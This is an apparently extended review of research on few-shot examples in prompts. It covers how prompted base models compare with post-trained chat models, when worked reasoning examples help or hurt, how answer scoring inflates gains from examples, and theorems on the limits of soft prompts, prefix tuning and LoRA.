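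Follow-up scores fell as the number of examples grew, eventually below those of the base model with no examples. Each example was a single exchange, so the model may have learned to treat every message as a new question. Extending URIAL's three examples to two turns each raised Llama 3.1 8B's follow-up score from 5.31 to 6.44, and adding three more two-turn examples in a separate, labelled group raised it to 6.71. Together, these changes closed more than half of the gap to the post-trained model's 7.73. For Mistral 7B v0.2, the best such prompt raised the score only from 5.55 to 6.31, compared with 7.21 after post-training.

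Zhao and colleagues used the same SkillMix examples for prompting and for fine-tuning. On the first answer, the two methods were about equal for Mistral with up to 50 examples. For Llama 3.1 8B, prompting was ahead with 3 to 30 examples, and fine-tuning needed 2,000 or more to match prompting's best score. On the follow-up, fine-tuning was clearly better, even though the examples were single exchanges for both methods. The prompted model copied the shape of its examples more rigidly.

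### How close the answers are

High scores don't show that a prompted base model gives the same answers as a trained one. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, measured this directly by comparing the sets of words A and B in two answers, after removing common words and endings:

similarity = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If each answer has 60 distinct words and they share 30, the similarity is 30/90, or 0.33. For each question, they took one answer from Llama 2 Chat and the most similar of five from the base model, both with 7 billion weights:

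| Prompt for the base model | Open-ended questions | Controversial questions |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| URIAL | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| URIAL with answers written by Llama 2 Chat | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Same, plus a summary of the answer to imitate | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Llama 2 Chat compared with itself | 0.34 | 0.36 |

Lake and colleagues conclude that a base model's answers can come about as close to its trained version's answers as the trained version's answers come to each other. This conclusion depends on the fourth row, where the prompt summarises the answer the model is supposed to reproduce. The comparison is also uneven, because the last row averages over pairs of answers while the others use the best of five. On average, the answers in the fourth row scored only 0.28 and 0.25. Mistral 7B did better with summaries, averaging 0.31 on the open-ended questions, slightly above the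 0.29 that its trained version scored against itself.

They also found that the base model usually answered controversial questions with yes or no, and its answer varied between attempts. The chat model more often presented both sides in one longer reply. Most of the helpful content in the base model's answers also appeared in the chat model's, so post-training seemed to combine and filter what the base model could already produce. This changes more than tone, but it fits the hypothesis.

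### Refusals and behaviour under pressure

Lin and colleagues tested refusals in a simple form, and URIAL's safety scores were high. The example about torture does not fully explain this, because Llama 2 70B scored 4.88 on safety with only the renewable energy example, which contains no refusal. The prompt also opened with a description of the model as able to reject some requests, which was probably enough for it to draw on refusals in its pretraining data. Even without such help, base models refused 48% of harmful requests in *Base LLMs refuse too*, compared with 90% for chat models.

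These were direct requests, though, made in a single message. None of the URIAL tests had a user who argued, disguised a request or kept trying over many turns, and Lin and colleagues showed a longer conversation only as a case study. Zhao and colleagues list safety among the subjects they left open. A norm that exists only as text in the prompt may well fail when a user pushes against it, because the user can contradict it later in the prompt, and models that saw conflicting labels tended to follow the most recent ones. Contrary examples can override post-trained norms too, but nobody seems to have compared how many examples are needed in each case.

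Fine-tuning on a little data doesn't guarantee safety either. Zhou and colleagues trained their model on 1,000 examples, 13 of which showed how to handle harmful requests. It responded safely to only 6 of 10 test prompts with malicious intent.

### Newer base models

All the base models in these comparisons date from 2024 or earlier. No published study seems to have repeated the URIAL tests of chat quality, follow-up questions and safety on a base model from 2025 or 2026, so it is unknown whether three examples could still rival current post-training.

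The nearest test is by Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, who used SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 with 3 to 32 billion weights. They measure how much information someone must add to a model with weights θ before it reaches a score of δ on a task T:

C(T_δ | θ) = min {length of P : score of P with θ ≥ δ}

P is a program that adapts the model. It can contain a prompt with examples, fine-tuning data or adapter weights, so the formula makes all three comparable. On this definition, the hypothesis holds if short programs let a pretrained model score highly on many difficult tasks.

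The tests covered maths, translation and IFEval, which checks whether a model obeys rules such as "use only lowercase". Prompts with examples, including URIAL, contained very little information and gave modest gains. Fine-tuning on some of the data gave larger gains, and the longest programs were adapters. The best IFEval scores required programs of a little over a megabyte, far smaller than the terabytes of pretraining text but far larger than three examples. After post-training, scores hardly improved with programs longer than about a kilobyte, although the post-training data had included material for both maths and IFEval.

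So the answer depends on how short and how good the adaptation must be, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues deliberately set no threshold. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) objected that earlier studies, including URIAL, never measured how much of alignment is superficial. The definition from Vergara-Browne and colleagues provides a measure, but not for conversation quality or refusals.

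*Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) compares refusals by the base and instruct versions of Olmo 3 7B. Post-training raised the refusal rate by 19 to 34 percentage points, depending on how the prompt described the situation, and lowered harmful compliance by 13 to 23 points. The base model received no examples, so the comparison measures the difference that examples would have to make up but does not test whether they could.

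Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, gave the base models behind Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 three examples each, but only as a reference point. In the trained versions, distinctive habits such as stock openings and closings emerged during the first stage of post-training, when a model imitates good answers. This fits the idea that post-training teaches a style. In the next stage, which trains on preferences, the two models' answers also became more alike in meaning, so this stage changed more than style.

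Repeating the URIAL tests on current base models would also produce results that are harder to interpret, because developers now add assistant-like text before post-training begins. Wang and colleagues found that "Okay" opens 83% of the artificially generated reasoning examples in the data for a late stage of Olmo 3's pretraining. When they replaced the word with "chicken" throughout that data and retrained the model, starting an answer with "Chicken" also led to careful reasoning. If three examples made such a model behave like a good assistant, they might be triggering behavior it had already learned from assistant-like text in pretraining.

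## Examples and reasoning ability in current models

The answers in a few-shot prompt can include the reasoning behind them. For the question "A baker has 12 rolls, sells 5 and bakes 8 more. How many are there now?", an ordinary example gives the answer as "15". A worked example gives it as "12 − 5 = 7, and 7 + 8 = 15. The answer is 15." In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) used worked examples to get models to write out their own intermediate steps, which they called a chain of thought. Each step a model writes becomes part of its input, so it can calculate 15 from the 7 it has already written instead of having to produce 15 directly.

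With eight worked examples, the 540-billion-parameter PaLM model set a record on GSM8K, a collection of school word problems, beating a fine-tuned GPT-3 that had a second model checking its answers. The examples seemed to improve PaLM's reasoning and not just the format of its answers, but most of that gain from examples has disappeared in newer models.

### Strong models do as well without worked examples

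Later in 2022, other researchers found that the phrase "Let's think step by step" could produce a chain of thought without examples. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) asked whether worked examples still add anything to such an instruction. They tested instruct models, mainly from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families, on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of high-school competition problems. Every prompt included instructions to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box.

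With eight worked examples, the stronger models were about as accurate as with the instruction alone, or less accurate. Choosing examples for their complexity, variety or similarity to the question made no real difference. Solutions written by stronger models, including DeepSeek-R1, generally worked better than the standard solutions but rarely beat the instruction alone.

Older and weaker models still benefited from examples. Llama 2 with 7 billion weights improved significantly, while Qwen2.5 with only 1.5 billion did best without examples, so size alone doesn't explain the difference. Cheng and colleagues suggest that newer models have seen large amounts of step-by-step reasoning in training. This is plausible because such text appears often in Olmo 3's late pretraining data.

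They also damaged the examples by shuffling the words or replacing some or all of them with "XXX". Accuracy mostly held up, and they conclude that strong models tend to ignore the examples, which slightly overstates the result. Llama 3.1 8B got 183 GSM8K problems wrong without examples and 182 with eight, but only 91 of these were the same problems. The examples therefore changed the outcome on about one problem in seven, and the gains and losses almost cancelled out. Almost any change to a prompt can have this sort of effect, so the examples affected the model's answers, but their content may not have been the reason.

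### How scoring can inflate the benefit

Some of the apparent benefit of examples comes from how software marks the answers. Cheng and colleagues found that common evaluation tools for GSM8K take the last number in a response as the answer. If a model solves the baker's problem and writes "The baker has [15] rolls, 3 more than the original 12", with the 15 in a box, the software reads 12 and marks the response wrong. A model that has seen worked examples ends its response as they do, with "The answer is 15", so the software marks it correct.

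When Cheng and colleagues scored the number in the box instead, the prompt without examples rose from a poor score to the best one. Under the old scoring, they had also blanked out more and more of the examples. Accuracy fell with each deletion, but examples that kept only the closing phrase "So the answer is" still helped.

Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, show how large this distortion can get. They gave Qwen2.5 7B worked examples from GSM8K, in which every solution ends with four hash signs and the answer. They then marked the same responses in two ways. One method searched for the hash signs, and the other asked the model to restate its final answer as a single number. The fourth column below divides the score from the first method by the share of responses with a valid answer:

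| Examples | Score, hash-sign method | No valid answer found | Score among valid answers | Score, restated answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 96.5% | 86% | 86.9% |
| 2 | 14.7% | 82.4% | 84% | 85.8% |
| 4 | 52.8% | 39.9% | 88% | 87.6% |
| 8 | 72.9% | 16.1% | 87% | 86.4% |
| 16 | 81.1% | 4.6% | 85% | 84.5% |

The examples didn't improve Qwen's arithmetic at all. They only taught it to type the hash signs, so the second column alone gives the false impression that Qwen quickly learns arithmetic from examples. An instruction that described the format had a similar effect, raising the score with one example from 3.0% to 83.3%. The same confusion between form and ability complicates the studies of scrambled labels, but here it accounts for nearly all of the improvement.

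### Worked examples that lower scores

Pushkin and colleagues also found that worked examples can do harm. They tested Qwen, Llama 3.1 8B and Mathstral, a model that Mistral trained specifically for mathematical reasoning. The last three rows give the best result with any number of examples from 1 to 16:

| Prompt | Mathstral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 83.8% | 88.6% | 67.3% |
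| With "Let's think step by step" | 86.1% | 90.9% | 81.4% |
| Worked examples from GSM8K | 74.2% | 87.6% | 80.3% |
| The model's own solutions as examples | 83.6% | 89.6% | 77.7% |
| Own solutions, written after "Let's think step by step" | 85.5% | 91.6% | 84.4% |

Mathstral lost almost ten points with the GSM8K examples. The loss for Qwen is less clear. The paper gives Qwen's best score with these examples as 83.4%, five points below its score with the question alone, but the paper's own results include the 87.6% shown here, which makes the loss only one point. Llama, which sometimes gives an answer before working it out, gained 13 points with the examples and just as much with the phrase "Let's think step by step".

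Most of Mathstral's loss disappeared when the examples were its own solutions to other problems, so the cause was mostly the style of the human-written solutions rather than the presence of examples. Pushkin and colleagues argue that adapting to an unfamiliar style and format distracts a model from the problem. A simpler explanation may be that the model copies solutions that spell out fewer steps than it needs.

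These are small models from 2024, and GSM8K is an easy test by current standards. None of the models was trained to write a long chain of thought before answering, as today's reasoning models are.

### Good reasoning traces that mislead

DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model in that sense. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek first trained it on thousands of examples of conversational reasoning, then used reinforcement learning, then did another round of each. *From Harm to Help* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the R1 team evaluated the model without examples because they worried that standard few-shot prompts might hurt reasoning models.

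Those standard examples may have been too crude for a model like R1, so Wang and colleagues used long solutions written by R1 itself. For each test question, they looked up the most similar questions in a collection of 114,000 and put up to three of them in the prompt, with their solutions. They tested five open reasoning models with up to 32 billion weights on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, and on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

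Every model did worse on both tests when given examples, and more examples lowered accuracy further. On AIME, accuracy dropped by roughly 6 to 16% with one example and by up to 35% with three. On GPQA, it dropped by 1 to 5% with one and 4 to 8% with three. Some of these models had learned to reason from R1's solutions. If reading examples amounted to a brief training run, more of the same material should have done little damage, so this result is also hard to reconcile with the gradient-descent theory. However, R1's solutions are very long, and a comparison with equally long irrelevant text would show how much of the loss comes from length alone.

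Wang and colleagues offer two explanations, based mainly on individual cases. The first is that a model treats a question similar to the example as if it were the same question. In their illustration, the test question is about eight-digit numbers that use the digits 1 to 8 and are divisible by 22. The example uses the same digits, but the task is to find two four-digit numbers that are as close together as possible, and the solution splits the digits into groups that add up to around 18. The model then writes that the digits in odd positions and those in even positions each add up to 18, which Wang and colleagues count as a mistake copied from the example.

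But the statement is true. The eight digits add up to 36, and divisibility by 11 requires the two sums to differ by a multiple of 11. Because 36 is even, the difference must also be even, so it is either 0 or 22. A difference of 22 would require sums of 29 and 7, but any four of these digits add up to at least 10. Both sums are therefore 18. The model may well have reached the statement by copying, but this case is poor evidence that copying caused an error.

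The second explanation, that a model fails to apply a useful method from an example, has better support. The test question is how people can sit in a row of 16 chairs so that nobody has neighbours on both sides. The example shows how to turn a seating rule into a list of forbidden arrangements, in that case adjacent pairs. The model should have listed the forbidden groups of three, but it applied a much stricter rule that no two people could sit next to each other.

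#### Removing the examples before the answer

For a question x and examples D, Wang and colleagues split the model's work into a chain of thought z and a final answer y:

p(y, z | x, D) = p(z | x, D) · p(y | x, z, D)

The examples can do harm through both factors. A quick fix is to delete them once the model has written z, which changes the second factor to p(y | x, z). This recovered some of the lost performance, but scores were still lower than without examples.

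Their full remedy, Insight-to-Solve (I2S), also keeps the example out of the final chain of thought:

1. The model compares the example question with the new one and lists what they share and where they differ.
2. It reads the example's solution and notes which techniques should carry over.
3. It solves the new question with these notes, but without the example.

A longer version, I2S+, adds rounds in which the model criticises and corrects its own reasoning. Both versions use extra computation, which can raise scores without any examples, so Wang and colleagues compared them with majority voting, where the model solves a question several times and the most common answer wins. These are the results on AIME:

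| Model | One attempt, no examples | 3 votes | I2S | 32 votes | I2S+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 42.0% | 46.7% | 48.0% | 52.0% | 51.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 14B | 50.0% | 51.3% | 54.0% | 62.0% | 60.0% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 36.0% | 39.3% | 41.3% | 44.7% | 42.7% |

I2S beat a single attempt by 4 to 6 points, but it beat a vote among three attempts by less than 3, which is less than one of AIME's 30 problems. On GPQA, I2S and the three-attempt vote were practically tied. With the larger budget, voting was slightly ahead on AIME, while I2S+ did better on GPQA for two of the three models. The method clearly prevents the harm, but these results give little sign that the examples add anything a few more attempts wouldn't.

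### Tasks where examples still help

R1 does benefit from examples on another kind of task. In *Explainable Sentiment Analysis with DeepSeek-R1* (2025), it sorted Amazon reviews into five levels, and its accuracy rose from 76.77% with no examples to 91.29% with 30. A likely reason is that the boundary between four and five stars is a convention of the particular dataset, which a model can't work out by reasoning alone but can learn well from examples.

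Examples can also partly make up for missing reasoning. *Assessing Readability with LLMs* (2026) measures how well models rank texts by difficulty. One example per difficulty level raised the rank correlation by 0.080 when the models gave a score directly, but by only 0.016 when they used built-in reasoning. More examples didn't improve the ranking on average, although the models kept getting better at naming the exact level.

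Recent commercial models can still gain a lot from examples when they have to answer immediately. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) describes a test in which the prompt defines a network of fruit names and the model must find which fruit lies two steps away. With reasoning switched off, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Terra passed 80% accuracy with 32 examples. A shuffled control scored clearly differently, so the models weren't just eliminating wrong options.

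Examples can help a model overcome a strong expectation from training. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) tests models on pictures that contradict what they know about the world. When asked to count in such pictures, the models often gave the correct number almost no probability. With 16 examples, Qwen3-VL 32B and Gemma 4 31B counted substantially better. The models presumably knew how to count already, so the examples mainly got them to rely on the picture.

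### A model with known gaps

In all of these tasks, the model could already have had the ability that the examples brought out. To test whether examples can supply a missing ability, Li, Zeller and colleagues (*LittleLearner*, 2026) built a model with deliberate gaps. They filtered educational web pages down to 88 billion tokens at the level of US elementary school (up to Grade 5) and trained a model with 5 billion weights on them from scratch.

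The filter seems to have worked well. When Li and colleagues ran it on 6,000 passages of more advanced text from another collection, it let 2.48% through, and only three of those contained concepts that were really out of scope. The resulting model, LittleLearner, correctly explains gravity as a force that pulls things down, but describes Schrödinger's cat as "a cat with two faces".

Li and colleagues gave LittleLearner maths problems from different school grades, with three examples for each kind of problem. They wrote the solutions in three styles:

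| Examples | Correct, up to Grade 5 | Correct, above Grade 5 | Average answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 6.0% | 352 characters |
| Full sentences | 36.8% | 5.9% | 374 characters |
| Equations only | 17.0% | 1.6% | 99 characters |
| Final answer only | 9.2% | 0.2% | 41 characters |

The examples strongly affected the length of the answers, but no style helped the model above Grade 5. Full sentences left its accuracy there almost unchanged. The two shorter styles lowered accuracy at both levels, probably because the model left out steps it needed. Something similar may have happened to Mathstral.

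Li and colleagues also tried explaining each method in simple language, for instance how to divide 3,432 by 12 digit by digit. The explanations changed neither the answers nor the accuracy.

This is the cleanest test so far of whether a prompt can supply a missing ability, and its result agrees with the artificial-language experiment, in which small networks failed on concepts absent from their training text. But the test has weaknesses. Even on elementary problems, the best examples added less than 3 points, so LittleLearner may just be bad at using examples, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that larger models could be better at it. The paper's appendix also describes hand-written solutions only for 43 elementary-school topics, so it is unclear whether the harder problems came with examples of their own kind. If they didn't, the examples were unlikely to teach the missing methods.

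The limit also appears with reinforcement learning. Training on problems from all grades only modestly improved performance above Grade 5, and including problems beyond elementary school made no difference. Larger versions of the model improved on problems from Grades 6 and 7, which still resemble elementary arithmetic, but not on those from Grade 8.

### What developers advise

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish guides that cover when to use examples. The guides draw on a lot of practical experience, but they are weaker evidence than the experiments because they don't include controlled comparisons of the same prompt with and without examples.

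According to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers models up to Claude Fable 5.1, examples are among the most reliable ways to control the format, tone and structure of Claude's output. The guide recommends examples that are close to the real task but varied enough that Claude doesn't pick up unintended patterns. Anthropic also says that worked examples shape how Claude reasons about similar problems, and suggests presenting each one as a problem, a method and an answer. This view is more optimistic than Wang and colleagues' results, but the two may be compatible, since a short statement of the method is closer to the notes in I2S than to one of R1's long solutions.

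OpenAI recommends examples more cautiously. Its *Reasoning best practices*, written for older models such as o3 and o4-mini, advises developers to try a prompt without examples first, and to add a few if they have complex requirements for the output. The examples should match the instructions closely, because a mismatch can lead to poor results. OpenAI's more general guide, *Prompt engineering*, still presents few-shot prompting as a way to steer a model towards a new task, and illustrates it with labelled product reviews.

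OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* recommends removing repeated examples and keeping those that express a product requirement or fix a measured weakness. OpenAI reports that leaner prompts raised scores by roughly 10 to 15% in a sample of its internal coding tests. The advice also covers repeated instructions and tool descriptions, so this result doesn't show whether using fewer examples contributed to the gain. *Using GPT-6.2*, OpenAI's guide to its latest models, has no advice on few-shot examples.

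Both companies recommend varied examples, and some experimental evidence supports this. In *Can Small Language Models Be Fine-Tuned to Reliably Reason about Cardinal Directions?* (2026), 16 examples raised accuracy in several set-ups by teaching small models to answer with a single lowercase word. In another set-up, all 16 examples used the same sentence template, but the test questions used templates that reversed its spatial logic. The model still applied the pattern from the examples, and its accuracy fell from 7.35% to 3.75%.

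## How soft prompts, adapters and fine-tuning work, and their proven limits

If written examples in a prompt don't give good enough results, a developer can use them to train parameters instead. The methods differ in which parameters they adjust and where in the network those parameters act. Researchers have proved several theorems about what each method can achieve. Many of these theorems also apply to few-shot prompts, because any written prompt is a special case of a soft prompt.

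### What each method trains

A model turns every token into a vector, called its embedding, by looking it up in a table. A few-shot prompt can only use vectors from that table. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (2021) describes prompt tuning, which doesn't have this restriction. The developer places some extra vectors, say 20, before the embedded input. The model processes them along with each training input, and gradient descent adjusts these vectors to make the correct answer more likely. The model's own weights stay frozen, and people usually can't read the resulting vectors.

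*Prefix-Tuning* (2021) puts trained vectors into every attention layer, not only at the input. In its experiments, training the input vectors alone gave much worse results. Results improved as the prefix grew to about 200 positions for summarising, but only to 10 for turning tables into text.

The most common adapter today is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves a weight matrix W₀ frozen and trains two thin matrices, A and B, beside it. For an input x, the layer computes

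h = W₀x + BAx

If x has n_in entries, h has n_out entries and the rank is r, then W₀ has n_in × n_out parameters, while A and B together have r(n_in + n_out) (*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, 2023). After training, the developer can add BA to W₀ once, so the model runs as fast as before. *LoRA* (2021) reports that, for GPT-3, the method trains 10,000 times fewer parameters than full fine-tuning and uses a third of the memory.

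Here are the counts for a model with vectors of 4,096 entries and 32 layers:

| Method | What changes | Numbers to train |
|---|---|---|
| Few-shot examples | Only the input text | 0 |
| Prompt tuning, 20 vectors | Vectors before the input | 81,920 |
| Prefix tuning, 20 positions | Vectors at the input of every attention layer | 2.6 million |
| LoRA, rank 8, one square matrix | A low-rank addition to that matrix | 65,536 |
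| LoRA, rank 8, four such matrices per layer | Low-rank additions throughout | 8.4 million |
| Fine-tuning one square matrix | All its entries | 16.8 million |

The 20-vector soft prompt has more parameters than LoRA on one matrix, so size alone can't explain any difference between them. Soft prompts also take up room in the context, which slows the model somewhat. According to *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023), prompt tuning became comparable to full fine-tuning only in models with about 10 billion weights.

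A soft prompt can be as short as one vector. In *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens*, Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026) trained one vector for each of 15 behaviours, such as answering in Spanish or in capital letters. They ran the same frozen model on each question twice, once with a written instruction and once with the vector instead, and adjusted the vector until the two runs produced similar probabilities. Used alone, a vector worked about as well as the instruction. Each vector was trained to reproduce something the model could already do when instructed, so this result doesn't show that a soft prompt can add an ability.

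### What one prefix vector does to an attention head

In 2023, Petrov, Torr and Bibi, in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, worked out how a prefix affects a single attention head. Without a prefix, the head's output at position i is oᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼvⱼ, where αᵢⱼ is proportional to exp(qᵢ · kⱼ). Now add one prefix position with key k₀ and value v₀. The exponentials for the input tokens stay the same, but the sum that divides them gains the term exp(qᵢ · k₀). If the prefix receives a share βᵢ of the attention, every other weight shrinks by the same factor:

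α′ᵢⱼ = (1 − βᵢ)αᵢⱼ

The new output is therefore a weighted average of a fixed vector and the old output:

o′ᵢ = βᵢv₀ + (1 − βᵢ)oᵢ

Suppose a head gives three input tokens weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and a prefix takes half of the attention. The weights fall to 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, so the first token still gets twice as much as the second. The output moves halfway from its old value to v₀. A different input would change how far the output moves, but it would still move towards v₀.

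With n prefix vectors, the output can move in up to n directions. But in the trained prefixes that Petrov and colleagues examined, the model spread attention over the prefix positions in nearly the same way for every input, so most of these directions went unused.

Full fine-tuning and LoRA can both change the matrices that produce queries and keys, so either can change which input tokens an attention head attends to most. Petrov and colleagues illustrate the difference from prefix-tuning with a small transformer trained to sort digits in ascending order. After full fine-tuning, it sorted them in descending order. With a trained prefix instead, it still attended to the zeros first, and its answer began 0, 0, 0, 1, 3, which was wrong in either order.

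The same algebra applies to few-shot examples. In a standard language model, tokens attend only to earlier text, so examples placed before a question act as a long prefix whose keys and values don't depend on the question.

This limit is less severe than it sounds. Moving an activation in a fixed direction can have a large effect. In the function-vector experiments, adding one vector made a model translate or give opposites. The formula also assumes that the layer's other inputs are unchanged, which is certain only in the first attention layer. Later layers compute their queries and keys from hidden states that the prefix has already altered, so relative attention can change. Petrov and colleagues first concluded that prompts and prefixes "cannot learn novel tasks that require new attention patterns", but later weakened "cannot" to "may not be able to", which is easier to defend for a network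 with many layers.

### Two examples that no prompt can fit

*Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (Wang, Chauhan and colleagues, 2023) gives a much stronger result for a network with one layer. It constructs a training set of two examples that no soft prompt, however long, can make the network reproduce. The inputs, (x₁, x₀) and (x₂, x₀), end in the same token, but the network has to produce a different vector at that token for each input.

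The proof follows from the weighted average above. Let g₁ and g₂ be the attention outputs at x₀ without a prompt, and let r₁ and r₂ be the attention outputs that would lead to the right answers. The prompt contributes a vector p, which depends only on the prompt and x₀ and is therefore the same for both examples. It would have to satisfy

r₁ = β₁p + (1 − β₁)g₁ and r₂ = β₂p + (1 − β₂)g₂

Take these values:

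| | First example | Second example |
|---|---|---|
| Output without a prompt | g₁ = (1, 0, 0, 0) | g₂ = (0, 1, 0, 0) |
| Output required | r₁ = (0, 0, 1, 0) | r₂ = (0, 0, 0, 1) |

The vector p can cancel g₁ in the first example only if its first entry is negative and its second is zero. The second example requires the first entry to be zero and the second to be negative. No vector meets both conditions, so a longer prompt doesn't help, because it only replaces one p with another.

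Training the feed-forward network after the attention layer easily solves the problem, because that network receives different inputs in the two cases. Wang and colleagues confirmed this with three such datasets. Beyond a certain length, adding more soft-prompt vectors no longer reduced the error, while LoRA with a rank of 2 brought it below 10⁻¹⁰.

The theorem doesn't carry over directly to large language models. It covers a single layer, under some conditions on its weights, and the two examples are designed for that layer. It also requires the network to output an exact vector, whereas a language model only has to give the right token the highest score. Wang and colleagues also show that a deeper network can't turn two different inputs into the same output if, in every layer, the outputs of the attention and feed-forward parts always change by less than their inputs do. No prompt can then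 make the network perform a task that requires this. But the condition holds only if the prompt vectors stay small, and when Wang and colleagues tuned a prompt for LLaMA 7B, the vectors kept growing until the error stopped falling.

### Networks that a prompt can make compute anything

Wang and colleagues also prove the seemingly opposite result that a transformer can be constructed to approximate any function in a broad class if it gets the right prompt. They divide the possible inputs and outputs into a fine grid, which leaves a finite number of functions, and build all of these into the weights. The prompt then only has to specify which one to use.

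*Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2024) shows that a much simpler setup, one attention head with a prefix, can approximate any continuous function of a point on a sphere. Each prefix vector marks a location on the sphere and stores the desired output there. The head averages these outputs, giving the most weight to the locations nearest the input, much as you might estimate a town's temperature from the nearest weather stations. More prefix vectors give a better approximation.

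The number of vectors may be absurdly large. For a sphere of dimension m and a permitted error ε, their bound on the prefix length grows like

ε^−(10 + 14m + 4m²)

The smallest m the theorem covers is 8, where the exponent is −378, so halving the error multiplies the bound on prefix length by more than 10¹¹³. A prefix as long as the bound is sufficient, and a much shorter one might also work, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that one of usable length will.

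This is consistent with the formula for a single prefix vector. In the 2024 construction, the prefix takes almost all the attention, so the head's original output contributes almost nothing. The head also has only one input token, so there is no relative attention between input tokens to preserve. For longer inputs, the construction needs fixed weights that already combine the tokens suitably, and the number of layers grows with input length.

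The theorems are compatible because they make different assumptions about the network. The two-example theorem shows that, for a given layer, there is a task that no prompt can teach it. The universality theorems apply to networks designed so that every task has a prompt. Petrov and colleagues say that their "pretrained" weights are "constructed rather than trained". *Ask, and it shall be given* also uses constructed weights to prove that a single transformer of finite size can compute any computable function when given the right prompt. *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (2025) achieves shorter prompts, but only by replacing a standard component of the network with a specially designed one.

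In *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (August 2026), Hsu and Lai prove that one attention layer with random, untrained weights can approximate any reasonably smooth function if it has a suitable soft prompt, so specially built weights are not needed. They calculate the prompt directly by solving linear equations. The size of the prompt vectors, their number and the width of the network trade off against one another.

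This makes universality less relevant to what a language model can learn from a prompt. A random network has no learned knowledge, so the soft prompt must encode the whole function, and the network only decodes it. The theorem shows that such a prompt exists, but not that a developer could find it by training on a few hundred examples, or that a few-shot prompt made of ordinary words could do the same.

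### Which tasks an ideal prompt can reach

*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) considers a model that follows Bayes' rule perfectly. As the earlier Bayesian formula implies, a long enough prompt can prepare such a model for any single task to which pretraining gave a probability above zero. A prompt generally cannot prepare it for a mixture of several tasks, or for a task that requires behaviour unlike anything in pretraining.

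The researchers tested this by training a small transformer and an LSTM on sequences of coin flips, each sequence coming from a coin with its own random bias. After k heads in n flips, the best estimate of the probability that the next flip is heads is (k + 1)/(n + 2). The first target was a coin that lands heads 20% of the time. After a prompt of six real flips, the estimate can only be a multiple of one eighth, so it can't be 20%. The next few flips will also still change it a lot. The researchers tried every possible sequence of six flips, and even the best fell short of the ideal performance that six soft vectors achieved.

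Soft vectors did better because they can put the network into internal states that no six flips would produce. The best of these states is presumably close to the one the network would reach after seeing very many flips of the right coin. With a vocabulary of V tokens, a single real token at the start of a prompt can select at most V different behaviours, but Petrov and colleagues construct a transformer in which a single soft vector can select any of the Vⱽ ways to assign an output token to each input token. For V = 3, that is 27 behaviours instead of 3. In LLaMA 7B, they found 24,426 different continuations by starting with each of the 32,000 real tokens in turn, and 46,812 through an incomplete search over soft vectors.

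The second target was a mixture in which each sequence came from either a 20% coin or an 80% coin, with equal probability. An ideal predictor starts at 50% and moves quickly towards one of the two values. A prompt can't produce this behaviour in a Bayesian model trained on coins of every bias, because the model's probability distribution over the coin's bias has only one peak after any series of flips. If the prompt has equal numbers of heads and tails, for example, the distribution peaks at 50%.

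The proof covers only prompts made of real flips, but in the experiment soft prompts with six or 25 vectors also fell short of ideal performance. LoRA and full fine-tuning both reached it. Soft prompts can also do things that the Bayesian account doesn't explain. They made an untrained transformer predict the mixture nearly as well as possible, although its predictions got worse quickly beyond the 50 flips used in tuning. They had almost no effect on an untrained LSTM.

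The theory is consistent with Xie and colleagues' artificial-language experiment, but the theory is hard to apply to a large language model because nobody can list its pretraining tasks. Genewein and colleagues also acknowledge that it may be unclear what counts as substantially new for a model that can carry out sophisticated algorithms.

The limit on mixtures may matter less in practice. Genewein and colleagues show that a Bayesian model that covers every possible program could be prompted towards any computable target, although the prompt might have to be very long. Large language models aren't that general, but they can process descriptions, so a user could write that the coin is one of two kinds. The limit therefore applies more clearly to prompts made only of examples than to prompts that also contain instructions.

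### Limits on ordinary text

Most of these theorems concern soft prompts, whose vectors can take any value. *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures*, a review from December 2025, still listed using prompts to approximate discrete functions as unexplored. In September 2026, *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, by Yu, Liu and colleagues, proved several results about hard prompts, which are made of real tokens.

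Finding the best prompt is NP-hard, even for a single question and answer, so no efficient method can find it for every possible transformer unless P = NP. The proof encodes logic puzzles in a transformer's weights, so it doesn't show that the search is hard for an ordinary model.

They also prove that text prompts of any practical length are not universal. For some sets of questions, no transformer can be prompted to give every possible set of answers with a small error. Much depends on the length of the prompt compared with the answer:

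- If the answer is much longer than the prompt, the prompt barely changes the model's average error per token.
- If the prompt is much longer than the answer, the model gives nearly the same answer to any two questions that have the same length and the same last token.
- If the prompt's length is proportional to the answer's, some transformers avoid both problems.

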